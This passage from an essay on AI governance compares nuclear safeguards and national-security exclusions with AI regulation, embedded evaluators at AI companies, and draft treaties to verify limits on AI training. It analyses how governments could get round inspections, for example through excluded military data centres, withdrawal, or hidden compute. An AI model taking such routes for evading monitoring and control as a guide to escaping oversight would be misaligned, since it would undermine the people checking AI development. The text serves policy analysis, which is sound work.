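It is uncertain how far judges would go in reviewing the AI Act's exclusion. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British telephone companies handing bulk data to the intelligence agencies, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Judges have less room under the AI Act, because that ruling depended on duties imposed on private companies, and Article 2(3) excludes security work even when private companies do it. But a court can still check whether a system is used "exclusively"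 for the excluded purposes. If records showed that a police force had been using the supposedly military software, the exclusion would not cover that use. The United States, by contrast, told the IAEA that no other party could interpret its exclusions or demand reasons for them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or security and leaves the definition of such AI to a presidential decree.

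The AI Act also has a rule much like managed access. If a police force develops its own high-risk system for face recognition, Article 78 lets it keep the technical documents on its premises. The force must give the regulator immediate access to them on request, but only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may read them. The system is still subject to the Act, and the regulator can check it without making its details public. This works partly because the regulator and the police belong to the same state, which can vet both. The United States could hardly give such a clearance to an IAEA inspector from another country.

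### Resolutions of the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly's broad resolutions on AI cover only civilian uses. The first, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, deals with AI systems "in the non-military domain". Resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments, has the same limit.

The Assembly takes up military AI separately, through its disarmament committee. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain. None of these resolutions is binding or provides for inspection, so limiting the broad ones to civilian AI exempts armies from very little.

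### Evaluators inside AI companies

No AI treaty has inspectors, but some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators by agreement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

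OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access. In September 2026 it published four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations the company chose. OpenAI agrees the scope of the work with each organisation, and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

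Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them in some detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
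|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Non-public information, by redaction | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and staff, for six people over four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
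| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

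### Scope, selection and redaction

OpenAI's agreed scopes resemble an eligible list, because the inspected party helps decide where inspectors may look. For example, METR plans to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run, so it could miss a problem in another.

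Transluce has less choice than the IAEA in one respect, because OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the initial terms, whereas the United States cannot veto what the IAEA selects from the US list. But Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, though the record will be incomplete because Transluce cannot request tests it does not know exist. The IAEA cannot produce a similar record for the United States, because the United States can leave an activity out of its declaration without telling the Agency.

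Employee-like access should help with that problem. An evaluator who can use a company's internal tools and talk to its staff may come across a test that nobody thought to offer. Transluce says it does not have comparable access at OpenAI.

A company can also choose which inspectors to admit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. The United States cannot replace the IAEA with an inspectorate it prefers, but it can reject individual inspectors, as OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team.

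Unlike managed access, redaction lets the evaluator see the evidence but withholds it from everyone else. The evaluator is usually better informed as a result, but readers have to take more on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much trust redaction can require. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions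 were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. A week later the company refused in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy might justify not publishing the material, but that it did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

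Byrne's argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the report secure. The danger White described comes from rival developers reading the evidence, and they would see a confidential copy only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably ask for precautions, such as letting members read the report in a closed room, which would be a form of managed access.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may prove more limiting than redactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks of advanced models depend heavily on how developers use them internally. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company, but other governments and the public will not see them.

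### Contracts are not treaties

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

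The point about authority is correct, since a bank cannot make its supervisor leave. The doubt about independence is harder to settle, but METR has publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

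The American agreement with the IAEA is also voluntary, but it has no fixed end date and is much harder to leave. Transluce's pilot will expire after six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

A company can also promise more than it puts into a contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee level" access in September 2026, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme announced in November fell far short of that (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start one. The evaluators can criticise the shortfall, but they can't take it to a body like the IAEA's Board. Transluce can appeal a dispute over its own terms only to OpenAI's executives and the foundation's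 committee.

In one respect, companies are easier to inspect than states, because governments can pass laws that bind them. The AI Act already gives regulators a right to the documentation of high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to their source code, without the company's consent. A parliament could also require outside evaluation of any company selling advanced AI in its country. No legislature can compel the United States in this way, and the IAEA needs US consent for every extension of its access.

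Governments can also use the law to block evaluators' access to a company. If the US government classified an AI company's work for the military, METR's staff could not lawfully examine it without security clearance, even if their contract with the company promised full access.

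## What the nuclear case implies for AI agreements between unequal parties

No AI treaty provides for inspections yet, but researchers have published several proposals for such a treaty, including a complete draft text. Many of their ideas come from the IAEA and the NPT. Like those, an AI treaty would have to work between countries of very different strength.

### Four inequalities

Computing power is the easiest inequality to measure. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China had about 15 per cent (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). By a 2024 count, only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with specialised AI chips.

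The gap in capability, meaning what a country's AI systems can do, has been narrower. If the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to an estimate by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Most countries also depend on other countries' chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. Each of the nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

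Finally, countries differ in their ability to reject a treaty or turn away an inspector without losing something they need. This ability depends on more than how much computing power a country has. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's AI chips but could hold up the production of new ones. A country that rents its computing power abroad could lose access to it at short notice.

The NPT sorted countries into two classes according to whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. AI has no comparable event, and a country can rank high on one of these inequalities and low on another. A treaty that gave permanent privileges to today's leaders might soon be favoring countries that no longer lead.

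### An IAEA, an NPT and a draft treaty

Belfield would begin with national laws that make companies report their largest training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This would give importers a strong reason to accept inspection but put much less pressure on the countries that control the chip supply. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries until that project's last phase.

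Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how inspectors would check such rules. They found that most of the technical methods needed years of further work, but that physical access could often replace them. For example, inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, while chips that report their own location need better protection against tampering. Export controls that keep chips in a few countries would make verification easier, because fewer governments would have to consent to this access, but they would also preserve the inequality in computing power.

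Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into checking that declared computers do what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared ones. These correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
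- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical methods are meant to protect models, data and code from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power, particularly if the same device that monitors a chip can switch it off. They suggest requiring approval from several parties before a chip is switched off.

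The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval. Within 120 days, every party must declare all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and put them under continuous monitoring. After that, parties need approval to move any AI chips and must request it at least 14 days in advance.

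An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system, and each would have a veto. Both would be bound by the same ban as everyone else, a major difference from the NPT.

### Secret facilities in the proposals

The draft treaty deals with military secrets more directly than the other works. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", but they do not exempt them. Article VII allows lighter access at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues add that other parties may consider these differences unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement.

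The draft also gives the two leaders a way to refuse some inspections. A party that suspects a secret data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must agree by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory with a single vote, without needing a security reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the council. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue under the draft, and the other leader would at least know about the veto.

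Gomes considers military computers that have no connection to the internet. Each chip could locally check an operating licence that someone renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expired. A government could then keep inspectors out of a building while keeping the computers inside it under the agreement, although a licence alone would not reveal what the computers were doing.

Neither the summaries of the two verification reports nor Belfield's abstract mentions a national-security exclusion. Scher and Thiergart leave some data centres out of monitoring, but only those with no AI chips or too few for a large training run. Even this is risky, because several centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together over a network. Military exclusions would carry the same risk, since a government could exclude five modest sites and use them as one large one. Baker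 and colleagues list limits on military AI among the rules their methods might verify, so they evidently do not assume that military work must be outside an agreement.

### Criticism of the nuclear model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Critics raise a similar objection to AI proposals that rely on a "club" of advanced countries, saying they would divide the world into haves and have-nots.

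Hatz thinks the analogy is useful despite the many differences between the technologies, partly because it also helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The review discusses the IAEA at length but does not mention the voluntary offers or the American exclusion. Judging from the review, AI researchers have paid much more attention to how the IAEA inspects countries without nuclear weapons than to how it inspects the five nuclear-weapon states.

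Rost (2026) is more critical in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates the IAEA and five AI arrangements on six standards from political theory. One is non-domination, meaning that nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Rost rates the IAEA system "strained" on this standard and calls the result "structural domination", because countries without nuclear weapons have little control over how others enforce the rules. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

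Rost rates the IAEA "strong" on accountability because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium. That rating is reasonable for Japan but generous for the nuclear-weapon states, where the Agency's yearly conclusion covers ten facilities. Rost does not discuss the voluntary offers in assessing the IAEA. They would have strengthened the charge of domination and weakened the accountability rating.

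Rost also objects that nobody can count an AI system's capabilities. A test can show that a model can design a weapon, but a model that fails the test may still be able to. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capabilities directly, but less so for one that limits chips or training runs, because inspectors can count chips. But better training methods can produce more capable models from the same chips, so Scher and colleagues' draft also bans research into such methods. That research would be far harder to inspect, especially in a secret laboratory, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can do some of it.

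### The participation argument for exclusions

Supporters of national-security exclusions can argue that strong states will not join a treaty without them. If the United States and China refuse to admit foreigners to their military data centres, a treaty that requires inspections there will lack the two countries with most of the world's AI computing, and will achieve very little. Both may join a treaty that exempts those sites. Inspectors can then gain experience at civil data centres, and the parties can extend the treaty as they come to trust each other.

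The nuclear record only partly supports the claim that strong states refuse inspection of military sites. The United States insisted on a national-security exclusion in its nuclear safeguards agreement, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows none. American law does, however, let the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection. In the first few years of the START I treaty, the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's strategic nuclear forces. American willingness to accept inspection seems to have depended more on what the United States got in return than on whether a site was military. It had to open its own bases to see Russian ones under START, whereas inspectors would visit Japanese plants under the NPT whatever the United States kept closed.

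A treaty with exclusions may also be worse than no treaty. Suppose China stops a project because it believes the United States has stopped a similar one, but the American project continues in an excluded laboratory. China would have been better off without the treaty. Baker and colleagues make the general point that restraint by one side can put it at a strategic disadvantage. The American nuclear exclusion does not mislead anyone this way, because everyone knows the United States has warheads.

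The nuclear precedent suggests that an AI treaty would be hard to widen later. IAEA inspection in the United States has shrunk since the 1980s, and the wider safeguards that all five nuclear-weapon states agreed to in 2010 have barely been put into practice. An AI treaty that relied on gradual extension would need a date for each step and some penalty for missing it. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged route to their treaty, from voluntary declarations and confidential exchanges about data centres to binding limits, but they call it hypothetical, and a government could stop at any stage.

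The argument about practice is stronger. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which experts would try to defeat the instruments they describe, many of which do not exist yet. Civil data centres are a good place for these pilots because military ones can use the same kinds of chips, so a method that works at a commercial site should largely work at a military one. In the nuclear case, inspectors do not learn how to measure a warhead by working at a commercial enrichment plant.

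### The purpose argument against them

Opponents can reply that exclusions may defeat a treaty's purpose. If the treaty limits the most capable AI systems, and governments develop these in secret facilities, inspectors will have access to other systems but not to the ones the treaty limits.

The most capable known AI systems belong to private companies. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet, though they expected this might change. An exclusion for military sites would therefore cover little of the most advanced work today, but it would give governments a reason to bring that work under the exclusion. A government that wanted to exceed the limit could take over a company's data centre, classify it and exclude inspectors without moving the chips.

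Whether a military exclusion defeats a treaty's purpose also depends on what that purpose is. Suppose a treaty requires companies to test, before releasing a chatbot, whether it would help a customer make a biological weapon. Excluding military systems would do limited damage to this treaty, because armies do not normally offer their systems to the public. The same exclusion would do great damage to a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence would be dangerous wherever someone built it.

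If governments insist on secrecy, excluding military work from inspection would do less harm than excluding it from the treaty itself, because chip sales records or a staff member could still expose a violation.

The strongest reason to be wary of the nuclear precedent is that the NPT permits the weapons work the United States excludes from safeguards. If an AI treaty banned large training runs for everyone, a large run in an excluded data centre would be a breach, and the exclusion would conceal it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds all its parties to the same ban, is a closer precedent for such a treaty.

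An AI treaty could resemble the NPT more closely if it allowed the leading states to train systems that it forbids to others. Their national-security exclusions would then hide nothing that the treaty prohibits them from doing, but other states would have agreed to a permanent disadvantage in a technology with far more civil uses than nuclear energy. Such a treaty would also give no protection against an accident in a leading state's own laboratory.

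### Withdrawal when computers can change task

The nuclear-weapon states' right to withdraw uranium from safeguards by giving notice is tolerable partly because turning that uranium into a weapon takes time. A government that takes reactor fuel from a factory still has to move it and enrich it further.

A data centre can stop running a translation service and start training a new model without anything leaving the building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which their draft requires approval. That is about 117 days of work for one chip, so reaching the banned level of 10^24 takes a hundred times as much:

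days to reach the banned level ≈ 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

A government would need a little over a day to exceed the limit with 10,000 chips, and under three hours with 100,000. Real projects would take longer, because chips lose some efficiency when they work together in large numbers. Even so, a right to withdraw a data centre from inspection by giving notice would be close to a right to break the limit. The draft's requirement of 14 days' notice for moving chips would not help, since the chips could stay where they were.

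Trained models create another difficulty. Removing 20 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall that shows in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on an inventory of models as they do on one of plutonium. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model inside one data centre, which inspectors would then watch closely.

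Scher and colleagues' draft allows a party to leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its larger groups of chips. This is much stricter than the NPT, which requires three months' notice and lets a departing country keep its nuclear plants. But it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft. The two countries could each have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Military commanders are unlikely to welcome a foreign switch in their computers. Without some physical obstacle, though, the notice period depends on the departing government keeping its promise.

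### Two states and three designs

A hypothetical example shows how these problems interact. State A has ten large data centres and State B has two, each with the computing power of 50,000 H100s. A uses three of its centres for military work, and B uses one. State C has none and rents computing from A. All three have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The table compares a list that each state chooses for itself, a complete list with managed access, and two versions of a fixed military allowance. It assumes that A and B have no undeclared data centres.

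| Design | Chips outside inspection in A | Chips outside inspection in B | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen list | 150,000 | 50,000 | A 2 hours, B 6 hours |
| Complete list with managed access | None | None | Depends on the restrictions inside each centre |
| Equal allowance of 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 20,000 | 14 hours each |
| Allowance of 10 per cent | 50,000 | 10,000 | A 6 hours, B 28 hours |

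If each state chooses which sites to list, it leaves off its military centres. This protects secrets best, but inspectors cannot detect a banned run at an unlisted site, however often they visit the others. The rule also affects the states very unequally, since A can hide more computing power than B has. B might respond by taking both of its centres off the list. C is even worse off, because its own work runs on A's civil computers, where inspectors can check it, while it learns nothing about A's military.

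A complete list includes all twelve centres, and inspectors can enter the military ones under restrictions. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that limits how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, which inspectors can verify by checking the cables, without reading any military software. The limit allows enough data to run a finished language model but too little for many groups to train one together. The groups must be small, because a large one could reach the banned level alone. By the formula above, a group of 128 chips, the example Scher and Thiergart give, could do so in about three months, while a group of 16 would need two years.

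This design gives by far the best chance of detecting a banned run, but it has two gaps. Inspectors still need sales records, intelligence or whistleblowers to find a thirteenth data centre. A military centre could also use existing models to do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but METR's finding that AI probably accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests it matters now. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for, which is much more intrusive than checking cables.

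A complete list also reveals where the computers are. The draft treaty permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in putting chips in declared centres because others could disable them more easily. B has more to fear from this than A because it has two sites and A has ten. After the attacks on Iran's safeguarded plants, B's government would be unlikely to dismiss the danger. C benefits most from this design if the inspectors publish their conclusions.

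Under a military allowance, each state may keep a fixed amount of computing power away from inspectors, who monitor everything else. A and B can keep their military work entirely secret, and each knows the most that the other can hide. But if the agreement sets a low limit, a state could use any allowance large enough to be useful to break it. If the other side wanted a year's warning before a banned run could finish, the allowance would have to be about 32 chips. With a limit a hundred times higher, it could be about 3,200, which an army might find useful. The allowance would also need regular cuts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an allowance that was safe at first would be nine times too large after two years.

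A and B would also disagree about the size of the allowance. With an equal allowance, B can hide a fifth of its computing power and A only a twenty-fifth. A 10 per cent allowance gives A five times as much as B and writes A's lead into the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, gave Japan a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. Japanese nationalists resented this, and Japan renounced the treaty in 1934. If C gets no allowance, it is in the same position as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But if every country gets 20,000 chips, a hundred countries can hide two million between them.

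Of these designs, only managed access gives B much reason to trust A when the limit is as low as the draft's. An allowance could work if the limit were far higher. A self-chosen list would suit only a promise about the listed sites, such as running safety tests on every model trained there.

### Leaders inspecting each other, and everyone else

If A and B were the only parties, each could enforce the agreement by threatening to close its own sites. If A invoked national security to keep B's inspectors out of a data centre, B could do the same to A's inspectors, so both would have a reason to keep exclusions rare. This probably helps explain why the United States accepted inspections under START that it has never accepted from the IAEA. The balance is imperfect because B has fewer sites to close, but each side has sites that the other wants to inspect.

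An agreement between two leaders is weak in a different way, because others can overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join and would deny AI chips to those that do not.

A party can discourage others from refusing inspections by threatening to close its own sites in return, but this threat loses its force between leaders and everyone else. Suppose party A is a leader in AI, and party C has no data centre and depends on A for computing. If A refuses an inspection, C can complain but cannot retaliate. The nuclear-weapon states have been in A's position since 1970, and they have used it to decide for themselves what inspectors may see.

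Scher and colleagues' draft combines the two kinds of agreement. It binds the leaders to the same ban as everyone else, so it avoids the NPT's unequal obligations, but it gives them much more control than the IAEA gives the nuclear-weapon states. They compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and no vetoes, while the council begins with only the United States and China, each with a veto. The treaty's technical staff must give both countries all the information they collect. The two countries can amend the treaty by mutual agreement, while other parties can only make recommendations. If the United States broke the ban, the council could not formally find a violation without American consent.

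Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of power, since no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. That is a good reason to give both countries a large role, but a weaker one for letting each block an inspection of itself. The draft could keep the two-member council for technical decisions and leave challenge inspections to a broader council, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters rule.

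Gomes worries that countries in the global South would have to use verification technology they could not govern. Gomes's proposed remedies include regional bodies, for example under the African Union, that would check compliance and settle disputes, and open standards so that no single company or country controls the instruments. Gomes also wants several parties to approve any decision to restrict a chip. These measures would give C some protection against unfair treatment, but C could see inside A's military data centres only if A accepted the same inspections as everyone else.

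C has the best chance of obtaining this before it signs, as the bargaining over the Additional Protocol showed. Countries with few computers may have similar influence over an AI treaty if the leaders need them to control exports, report smuggling or refuse to host secret data centres. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the most influence, since nobody can track new chips reliably without their help. If they helped only on condition that inspectors could enter American and Chinese military data centres under managed access, the leaders would find it harder to refuse than if C asked alone.
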